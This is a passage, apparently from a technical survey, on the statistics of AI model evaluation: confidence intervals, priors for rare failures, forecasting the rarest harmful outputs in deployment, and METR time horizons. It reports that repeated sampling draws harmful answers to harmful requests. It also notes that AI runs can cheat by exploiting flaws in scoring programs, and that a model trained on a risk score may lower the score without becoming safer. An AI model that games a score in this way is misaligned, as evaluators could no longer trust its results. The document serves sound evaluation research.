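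Miller works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions (B) is then 1/12, the average variance within a question (W) is 1/6, and the correlation between runs of the same question is 1/3. With six runs of each question, the design effect is 1 + 5/3 = 2.67. An analyst who pools all the answers as if they were independent would therefore report a standard error that is too small by a factor of about 1.6 for a claim about new questions.

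Extra runs do help if the analyst first averages the answers to each question. With K runs, the variance of the score falls to (1 + 2/K) / 3 of its single-run value. Two runs remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and no number can remove more than two thirds, because the variation between questions remains. Reruns could therefore narrow the interval by at most 42% in this example, compared with Zhou and colleagues' limit of 14% on real programming problems.

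Miller advises against reducing run-to-run noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random an AI model's answers are. In a true/false version of the example, a model at zero temperature would get the same half of the questions right on every run and the other half wrong. The variance between questions would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning the test could not reduce it. The model tested would also behave differently from the one people use.

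Many evaluations use another AI model to grade answers, and repeated grading has the same limitation as repeated answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had AI models judge the same answers ten times. The ten ratings carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones, because a grader that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again. None of the intervals above accounts for such mistakes. Arawjo found in simulations that statistical tests on uncorrected AI grades produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement between human and AI graders, this risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect. Arawjo recommends having people grade a sample of the answers and using their grades to correct both the score and its interval.

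### Mixed models in NIST AI 800-3

Instead of correcting a simple average, an analyst can fit a statistical model that represents the sources of variation directly. Keller and colleagues recommend this approach in AI 800-3, their February 2026 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They use generalized linear mixed models, which a basic example can illustrate:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question.

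The log-odds of a success probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and about 2.2 when p is 90%. The statistical model is "mixed" because it estimates each AI model's ability as a separate fixed quantity but treats question difficulties as random draws from a common distribution, often a bell curve. To estimate accuracy on new questions, the analyst averages the predicted success probability over that distribution.

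Keller and colleagues compared mixed models with simpler methods on simulated data and on results from 22 AI models. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates and differed mainly in the width of their intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, the simple average gave a valid but wide interval for accuracy on new questions. Averaging several runs per question narrowed it, and a mixed model narrowed it further. For accuracy on the published questions alone, the simple average gave an interval that was much too wide. Some pairs of AI models may therefore differ clearly on the published questions without the results supporting a claim about new ones.

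A mixed model can also show whether an evaluator should add more runs or more questions. The tested AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about tables of penguins and judgments of whether logical arguments are valid. Results varied more from question to question on the penguin task, and more from run to run on the logic task. If one AI model had 83% accuracy on both tasks, with one run per question and the same number of questions, the standard errors would be equal because p(1 − p) is the same. Extra runs per question would then narrow the interval more for the logic task, while the penguin task would need new questions.

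The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. NIST claims the gain in precision for mixed models that are "well specified", meaning that their assumptions fit the data, and notes that analysts can check some of these assumptions. A mixed model with a term for each question but none for the passage behind it still treats questions about the same passage as independent. With 20 passages, ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3, its interval would be about half as wide as it should be, as would the usual one. The basic equation also assumes that a question is harder or easier by the same amount for every AI model. If one AI model is unusually strong in chemistry and weak in biology, the equation would give wrong estimates of which questions are hard for it, and plotting the errors by subject could reveal this. A simple average is a useful check because it needs no assumption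 about how question difficulty is distributed. If the two methods give clearly different accuracies, the analyst should find out why before trusting the narrower interval.

### Pooling and priors in HiBayES

Tests of AI agents often have few results for each kind of task, because a single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, addresses this with partial pooling. This method moves the estimate for each group of tasks toward the average of related groups, and moves it further when the group has fewer results.

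A simplified version shows the mechanism. Suppose the prior has a mean of μ and as much weight as k earlier results. After x successes in n attempts, the estimate is

(x + kμ) / (n + k).

If an AI agent succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts, and the prior has a mean of 50% and the weight of k attempts, the estimated success rate is 83% for k = 2, 70% for k = 10 and 58% for k = 40. After 900 successes in 1,000 attempts, all three values of k give estimates between 88% and 90%. The prior therefore matters most on small tests, where pooling is also most attractive. HiBayES works with log-odds and estimates how strongly to pool partly from the differences between groups, but two or three groups provide little information about how much groups typically differ.

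In one example, Luettgau and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. They argue that conventional error bars are too narrow, but they compare standard errors with 95% intervals, which span about four standard errors. The usual 95% formula gives 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, almost the same as the HiBayES intervals. With this many items, pooling made almost no difference to the separate results for coding and reasoning.

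The estimate of overall performance did change, from about 78% with a plain average over all items to roughly two thirds with HiBayES. The plain average is higher because it weights every item equally and most items test reasoning, whereas HiBayES weights coding and reasoning equally. Luettgau and colleagues call the plain average an overestimate, but the two figures estimate different quantities.

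The evidence for HiBayES is stronger on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. With about ten attempts per task, most tasks had either no successes or no failures. A binomial model fits such data poorly, so Luettgau and colleagues also tried a beta-binomial model, in which the success probability for each combination of AI model, task and setting is itself a random draw. For n attempts, its variance is

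np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r),

the binomial variance multiplied by the design effect. On a measure of how well each statistical model would predict new results, the beta-binomial version did better. It is a sensible default for agent tests with repeated runs, where overdispersion of this kind is common.

HiBayES requires analysts to state their priors and recommends simulating results from them before fitting, to check whether the priors imply plausible scores. But Luettgau and colleagues don't recompute their own results with different priors, so their examples don't show how much the priors matter. They also treat two AI models as equivalent if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. A small test can meet this condition simply because its interval is wide. If one model succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts and the other in 5 of 10, the Wilson intervals are 40% to 60% and 24% to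 76%, so the models would count as equivalent even though their true rates could easily differ by 20 points.

Priors that suit ordinary benchmarks can be poor choices for very reliable systems. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for overall performance is centered on a success rate of 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 in log-odds. An agent that fails 1 task in 1,000 has log-odds of success of 6.9, more than six standard deviations from that center. If the agent succeeded on 50 of 50 tasks, the most likely log-odds under a bell-shaped prior with this center and spread would be about 3. That corresponds to a failure rate of about 5%, which is 50 times the true rate. The estimate would be cautious, because it understates the agent's reliability, but it would depend more on the prior than on the test results.

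## Estimating rare failures from few or no observed ones

A test with no failures still gives evidence against high failure rates, and the simplest calculation needs no prior. If an AI model fails each of n independent trials with probability p, it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, an analyst can reject every p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains satisfies

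(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For n = 1,000, the upper bound is 0.3%, and an AI model with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 trials without a failure aren't enough to show that.

Supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. An AI model whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 would pass them all only 5% of the time, and one with a tenth of that rate would do so 74% of the time. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Estimating a rate takes more trials than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million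 trials.

The trials must also be independent and resemble actual use. Suppose the 1,000 trials are 100 prompts run 10 times each, and each prompt always gives the same result. The 900 reruns add no information, so the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%, and there could be as many as 30,000 failures in a million uses. If results for the same prompt are only partly correlated, the design effect puts the bound between 0.3% and 3%.

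### How the prior affects a clean result

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior for p and multiplies it by (1 − p)^n, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials. With a uniform prior and no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound is 0.30%, almost the same as before. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, has density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), so it gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. With this prior, the upper bound is 0.19%.

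If no failures occur, both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the uniform bound stays about 1.6 times as high as the Jeffreys bound no matter how many trials are run. The bounds move closer together as failures are observed. After 10 failures in 10,000 trials, the uniform bound is 0.170% and the Jeffreys bound is 0.163%.

*Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (Tian, Lewis-Beck et al., 2022) reviews default priors for data with few failures. Statisticians chose many of these priors because their intervals have good coverage. But if the true failure rate is 0.2%, 1,000 trials produce no failures 13.5% of the time, and the Jeffreys upper bound is then 0.19%, which is too low.

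The uniform prior isn't neutral either. Before any test, it assigns a 99.9% probability to failure rates above 1 in 1,000, which few people would believe about a rare kind of failure in a carefully trained AI model.

Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability research, is for assessors who can't defend any complete prior. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes it, the assessor specifies only the parts of the prior that earlier evidence justifies. The analyst then considers every prior that fits those parts and reports the weakest support any of them gives to the reliability claim.

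A simple case shows how this works. An assessor has a prior confidence of θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most b, a less demanding limit. The least favorable prior puts the whole of θ exactly at ε, where a clean test is least likely among the rates the assessor trusts. It puts the rest just above b, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as possible. After n clean trials, the confidence in the claim is at least

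θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

With ε = 1 in 10,000, b = 1 in 1,000 and n = 1,000, the confidence is at least 96% if θ = 90% and at least 71% if θ = 50%. For the same claim and test, a uniform prior gives 63% and the Jeffreys prior 84%. The method leaves the assessor one number to justify, θ, and a regulator can see how much of the final confidence came from it.

Nobody would hold a prior concentrated at two points, so the result is a limit on confidence rather than a best estimate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that this result gets closer to that of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more of the prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to trials that may depend on one another and to tests with some failures.

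### The same average with different risks

Even an exact average failure rate doesn't determine how likely repeated attempts on one input are to produce a failure. Suppose an AI model fails 0.1% of the time on every input. In 1,000 attempts on one input, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. If instead 0.1% of inputs always cause a failure and the rest never do, the chance of a failure in 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen input is 0.1%, the same as for a single attempt.

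Running each input once can't distinguish these two cases, however many inputs are tested, because in both cases each result is a failure with probability 0.1%, independently of the others. Running each input twice would distinguish them. With 10,000 inputs, both cases would then produce about 20 failures, but in the first case nearly all would fall on different inputs, while in the second about 10 inputs would fail twice.

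The beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. Each input has its own failure probability p, which comes from a beta distribution with density proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). The average failure rate is α/(α + β), and the correlation between two runs on the same input is 1/(α + β + 1). Averaging (1 − p)^k over the beta distribution gives

chance of no failure in k attempts = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

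Each factor is the chance that the next attempt goes well, given that all earlier ones did. The factors approach 1, because an input that has survived many attempts is probably one that rarely causes failures. The average failure rate is 0.1% in every row of this table:

| Failure probabilities across inputs | Correlation between runs | At least one failure in 10 attempts | In 1,000 attempts | In 100,000 attempts |
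|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.1% | 0 | 1.0% | 63% | 100% |
| Beta, α = 1 | 0.001 | 1.0% | 50% | 99% |
| Beta, α = 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 21% | 50% |
| Beta, α = 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.7% | 4.6% | 8.8% |
| 0.1% always fail, the rest never | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A correlation of 0.01 barely changes the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts at the same input, but it cuts the chance in 1,000 attempts by two thirds. For a given average failure probability, the chance of at least one failure is highest when every input has the same probability, so an analyst who assumes this overstates the risk from retrying a typical input. With one attempt at each of 1,000 different inputs, the chance is 63% in every row. The correlation therefore matters when people retry a request, when many users send the same one, or when software regenerates responses automatically.

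In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how repeating 313 harmful requests affected the responses of five small open AI models. When they took only the most predictable response to each request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they took 10,000 random responses to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1.6% to 64%, and Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 18%.

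These figures depend heavily on the AI model that judged the responses, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1 safe response in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one response in a set of 10,000 safe ones. To measure rare failures, an evaluator needs a judge whose false-alarm rate is well below the failure rate, or people who check every flagged response.

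### Repeated attempts and probabilities near zero

Earlier studies found that when AI models got k attempts at each problem in a benchmark, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell roughly as a power law, a × k^(−b). The same pattern appeared when "success" meant getting an AI model to comply with a harmful request. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* On a single problem with success probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially and therefore much faster than a power law.

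The answer lies in the spread of p across problems. After k attempts, an AI model has probably solved every problem with p well above 1/k, so the unsolved ones mostly have p below about 1/k. The number of such problems depends on the density of p near zero. If that density is C × p^(b − 1), then replacing (1 − p)^k with the close approximation e^(−kp) gives

share of problems still unsolved ≈ ∫ C p^(b − 1) e^(−kp) dp = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

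where Γ(b) is a constant for any given b. Once most problems are solved, this share is almost equal to the negative logarithm of the success rate, so the power law follows. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b can arise only if the density near zero has this form. For a beta distribution, b equals α.

The explanation was checked on two existing datasets. One had 10,000 attempts by each of seven Pythia models (small open language models) at 128 math problems. The exponent b rose from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. Ten times as many attempts divide the negative logarithm of the success rate by 2.3 when b = 0.37, but by only 1.5 when b = 0.19. The other dataset covered 159 harmful prompts. On these, Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful responses rose faster than a power law would predict. Every prompt had succeeded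 against it within the limit of 10,000 attempts, so there was no cluster of prompts with success probabilities near zero.

Forecasters usually fit a straight line to the success rates on logarithmic scales and extend it. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the number of successes on each problem and use it to predict the success rate with more attempts. They treat a problem with no successes as having a success probability below 1 divided by the number of attempts, rather than zero. In simulations with a known exponent, their method reduced the relative error about tenfold. On real data, the two methods agreed closely for the math problems and less closely for the harmful prompts. For those prompts, the original researchers had drawn responses in batches of 60 and stopped after the first success, so the attempts were not strictly a fixed number of independent trials.

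*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) also finds that the standard fits predict poorly from limited data. It proposes a beta-binomial estimator and a sampling plan that spends more attempts on the harder problems, where success probabilities are closest to zero.

No estimator can recover information that the attempts don't contain. If a prompt produces no harmful response in 10,000 attempts, its probability of producing one could be anywhere between zero and about 0.03%, by the zero-failure bound. A power law implies that every prompt eventually produces a harmful response. If 5% of prompts never can, the share that have done so levels off at 95%, but the first 10,000 attempts may not show this.

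### Forecasting the worst inputs in a larger deployment

A deployed AI model receives many inputs that no test contained, so the risk depends on the few inputs with the highest failure probabilities. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how high those probabilities will get in deployment, using a much smaller set of test inputs.

The first step is to find each test input's elicitation probability, the probability p that a random response to that input shows the behavior in question. This probability is informative even when no failure occurs. An input with p = 1% and one with p = 1 in a billion would both usually pass a single trial, but the first is much more likely to fail.

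They then convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which spreads out the very small probabilities and can take any value, so that converting a forecast back always gives a probability between 0 and 1. Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. For the i-th highest of m test scores, this share is about i/m. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

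log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

To forecast the highest score among n inputs, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

For example, suppose 1 test input in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^(−6), and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10^(−4). The magnitude of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The straight line implies that it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of inputs, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The highest elicitation probability would then be about 0.2% among 10,000 inputs and 1.7% among 100,000, even though no test input had a probability much above 0.01%.

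The justification for the line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the rescaled maximum approaches one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S is a straight line in the tail. The theory doesn't determine which type applies to an AI model's scores. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel type partly by analogy with how regularly an AI model's training error falls as computation increases, and then test the choice.

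The main tests used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 AI-written inputs for each, and four Claude models of 2024. Jones and colleagues forecast from 100 to 1,000 inputs to between 10,000 and 90,000. They compared the Gumbel method with a lognormal fit, which treats −log p as lognormal and the scores ψ as a bell curve, and uses all the test inputs rather than the top ten. The errors below are average absolute errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of 10:

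| Forecast | Gumbel | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n inputs | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs above a set probability, from 100 test inputs | 0.84 | 3.3 |
| The same share, from 1,000 test inputs | 0.76 | 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure with one response per input, from 1,000 test inputs | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest probability, the Gumbel method was typically off by a factor of about 50, and the lognormal by about 250. The Gumbel forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the lognormal.

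The lognormal fit fails because a bell curve falls away faster than a straight line on this scale. If the two agree at 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, a score that the line puts at 1 in 100,000 is about five times as rare under the bell curve. More test inputs made the lognormal forecasts of the share worse, because they fixed the curve more precisely to ordinary inputs. But when only 100 test inputs were used to forecast the highest probability for 10,000, the lognormal was about as accurate as the Gumbel method (2.10 against 2.15). Ten of 100 inputs may not reach far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold.

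Some forecasts also missed by much more than the averages. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10. If this figure and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

Most of these tests used the probability of one exact response, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings with the same content. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 inputs and counted those containing a key term. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when using the highest probability in the test set as the forecast. This is better evidence for practical use, although 100 responses can't measure probabilities much below 1%,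 and the forecasts extended to at most 10,000 inputs.

They also used the forecasts to choose which of two AI models would write the more effective test inputs on a fixed budget. They chose correctly in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options actually differed by more than a factor of 100.

### Measuring small probabilities directly

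Better estimates of elicitation probabilities would improve such forecasts, but plain sampling takes many responses to produce them. Even after 10,000 responses, an estimate of 0.1% has a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which applies the same correction as reweighting inputs. They draw responses from an altered version of the AI model that misbehaves more often, then weight each response by how likely the original model is to produce it relative to the altered one. If the original is a hundredth as likely to give a harmful response, that response counts as 0.01 of a failure.

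In the paper's tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than plain sampling to produce matching estimates. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. It can also miss failures that the altered version rarely produces. The correction is exact only on average, so a sample that happens to contain none of those failures gives too low an estimate without any warning.

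Angell and colleagues also had an AI model reword 309 requests 25 times each without changing their meaning. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of responding harmfully to one request was about 1 in 8 million, but it rose to 28% for the worst rewording. An elicitation probability therefore describes one exact wording. They then used 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%. But a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both groups, and the second group is little more than twice the size of the first, so the result is weak evidence about new kinds of request.

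*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes exploring rare events from estimating their probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that a search can find a failure without showing how likely it is. The paper estimates the probabilities of individual rare events directly instead of forecasting them.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of failures too rare for OpenAI's simulation of real conversations. The method does not need access to a model's weights. The paper applies it to 10 open and two frontier AI models to estimate how often inputs make them use excessive computing resources. The estimates are reproducible because they are based on an explicit reference distribution of prompts, but they match the rates in actual use only if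 people's prompts follow the same distribution.

### Where extrapolation breaks

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the most direct test of the Gumbel forecast so far. Using WildChat conversations with prompts marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low even though it extrapolated only about eightfold, from 250 prompts to 2,050. The measure is narrow and the prompts come from one dataset, but the prompts are real, unlike the AI-written inputs in the main tests by Jones and colleagues.

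Their mathematical analysis divides the error into three parts. One is noise from the particular test inputs, which tends to make forecasts based on the top ten scores too high. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues found more forecasts too high than too low. Another comes from a curved tail. The forecast is too low if high scores are more common than a straight line implies, and too high if they are less common.

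The third part comes from a separate, rare kind of failure that the test missed. In the earlier example, the line predicts that the highest failure probability among 100,000 inputs is 1.7%, and it implies only about 0.1 failures in total if the AI model responds once to each input. Suppose that 1 input in 5,000 is of another kind, on which the model fails half the time. A test of 1,000 inputs has an 82% chance of containing none of these. The 100,000 inputs would contain about 20 of them and produce about 10 failures, a hundred times as many as the line implies. Fitting a better curve to the same test scores would not help, because ordinary inputs may carry no information about the missing kind.

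Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the AI model so that its high scores follow a straight line. On WildChat prompts not used in training, this reduced the squared error of forecasts for one small model by a factor of about 3. They caution that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so an evaluator would need other measurements as a check.

Forecasts can also fail when the inputs change. Jones and colleagues assume that test inputs and inputs in use come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately broke that assumption in a harmless game where an AI model must keep a password secret. When the test inputs came only from the mildest category and later inputs came from the other categories, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two input distributions can be almost identical by standard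 overall measures and still have very different extremes in a large enough deployment. In the example with the rare kind of failure, adding that kind changes only 0.02% of the inputs.

The forecast is also noisy because it relies on only ten extreme observations. If the 1-in-1,000 input in the example had an elicitation probability of about 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a threefold difference, the forecast for 100,000 inputs would fall nearly sixfold, from 1.7% to 0.3%. Jones and colleagues found that averaging forecasts over many random test sets roughly halved the error in the predicted share of inputs above a given elicitation probability, but a developer usually has only one test set. Using more of the high scores reduces the noise but risks including ordinary inputs that don't follow the line.

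The size of the extrapolation also matters. Jones and colleagues tested deployments only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. They expect the line to continue to billions of inputs, but going from 1,000 inputs to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and nobody has checked it against actual outcomes.

The forecast assumes that inputs are drawn at random, which is false when users adapt. It assumes the 1-in-100,000 input appears about once in 100,000 messages and gets one response. But a user who found that input could send it again, and 100 attempts with a 1.7% failure rate would produce at least one failure about 81% of the time. Other users could copy the input or improve on it. Jones and colleagues leave adaptive users to later work, and suggest updating the forecast during deployment by tracking the highest elicitation probabilities in real traffic. This could detect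 a change in what users send, but only after the change had begun.

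## How time horizons are computed and how errors in task length affect them

A time horizon summarizes successes instead of failures, but for the strongest AI models it also depends on a few extreme observations, in this case the longest tasks. Unlike a benchmark score, it is calculated using the time each task takes a human, which METR knows only roughly.

### From task attempts to a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks in 79 task families. It contains 66 very short tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes about three seconds. Another 157 tasks, in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, come from the HCAST collection, and the remaining five are open-ended research problems from the RE-Bench collection. A program scores every attempt.

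METR pays professionals to attempt each task, typically about four times according to Nguyen and Fithian, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's human time. If the successful attempts took one hour and four hours, the human time is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable measurements and relies on an expert's estimate. In the RE-Bench tasks, people had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR sets the human time at 8 hours and counts an AI model's run as a success if it reaches the average human score.

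Each AI model attempts each task about six to eight times. METR's reviewers also check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and correct the scores. The calculation then assumes that

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's human time, h is the AI model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the probability is 50% for any slope.

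To limit the influence of large families, Kwa and colleagues give each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four single-task families. For each AI model separately, the calculation finds the h and β that maximize

Σ w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)],

where the sum runs over the tasks, w is the task's weight, S is the share of runs that succeeded and p is the success probability on the curve. With equal weights and the same number of runs per task, this would be the usual maximum-likelihood fit for independent runs.

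Solving the curve for t gives the horizon at any success probability q:

horizon at q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β).

For q = 80%, the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes when the slope β is 1 and 15 minutes when β is 2/3.

METR computes its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task. It recalculates the weights and refits the curve for each resample, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The original paper used 10,000 resamples. The interval accounts for random variation in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not for errors in the human times or in the shape of the curve. Because all AI models face the same tasks, comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest.

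### A suite with few long tasks

METR (2026) created the current suite by adding 73 tasks to the original 170, removing 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The change moved horizons in both directions (95% intervals in parentheses):

| AI model | 50% horizon on the original suite | On Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
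| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |

These figures predate a March 2026 correction to the fitting procedure that lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but attributes most of the differences to the tasks and to random noise. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

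The added long tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, whose upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Most intervals on the new suite still run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls it "nearly saturated", meaning the best AI models already solve most of it. When METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. METR included longer tasks in its November 2026 update to address the shortage of long tasks.

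The longest tasks can establish little about a model's time horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6 is an example. Alexander Barry's March 2026 analysis for METR gives the model a 50% horizon of 11 h 59 min and an 80% horizon of about 1 h 10 min, which implies a slope of about 0.6. With these values, the predicted success rate falls from 56% for 8-hour tasks to 37% for 30-hour tasks. A 50% horizon of 24 hours with the same slope would raise those rates only to 66% and 47%.

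Doubling the horizon therefore raises expected success on the longest tasks by only about 10 percentage points. If an AI model either always solves or always fails each of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, its success rate on them has a standard error of about 9 points. Shorter tasks also help determine the horizon, but only through the assumed shape of the curve.

### Known topics and public tasks

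An online critic of the original suite made a similar point about shorter tasks. Only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the horizons of leading AI models fell for much of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but failed all six of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon was just under an hour. The critic also noted that the task topics are public and that many tasks are cybersecurity or machine-learning exercises. Developers could train on similar exercises, deliberately or not, and one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a horizon. The critic did not claim that any developer was trying to do this.

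In reply, a METR researcher argued that the overall trend does not depend on the choice of curve. Another commenter argued that even a single 50% horizon depends little on that choice. If task times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, an AI model that solves 70% of the tasks will have a 50% horizon near the 70% quantile of task times, whichever S-shaped curve the analyst fits. Single horizons are still imprecise. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, wrote that he did not know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

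Barry tested one version of the concern about training by leaving out the 34 tasks whose instructions and solutions are public. Most 50% horizons rose or fell by at most 5% to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min.

Almost all of that fall came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of runs on four of them, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% of runs on one of those four and 100% on the other three. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. In RE-Bench tasks, the model must get the best possible score on some measure, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such work in general. Barry concludes that the fall probably reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

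That explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot confirm it, because a real strength and leaked solutions would both raise scores on these tasks. A stable horizon on private tasks also doesn't rule out training on similar material. The exact instructions for those tasks are secret, but short descriptions have been published.

### Systematic errors in human times

If a 50% horizon is close to a success rate expressed in human time, errors in human times affect it directly. Some of these errors shift all the times in the same direction.

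METR leaves out failed human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter. A person who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish. In the original paper, about 460 attempts on HCAST tasks produced 286 usable successes, and on longer tasks the success rate was often below half. Kwa and colleagues left failures out partly because many seemed irrelevant to AI models, since participants earned more by giving up early and moving on to a task they could finish, and some lacked the right expertise.

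According to Kwa's note, the human times would be about 25% longer if METR used the ordinary average of successful times instead of the geometric mean, and shorter if it timed the best engineers, who would be faster than its participants.

The largest known difference in task time is between newcomers and people who already know the material. On real problems in METR's code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A two-hour horizon refers to work that takes a capable newcomer two hours, so a company that reads it as two hours of an experienced employee's work would overestimate what the AI model can do.

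Estimates can also be biased at some task lengths but not at others. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks, they had only the time ranges that annotators had assigned. They gave each task in the range below 15 minutes a human time of 3.9 minutes. This was far too low for the four such tasks they had people attempt, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their estimate of two hours for tasks in the range of one to four hours was roughly right for the two they measured, which took between two and three hours.

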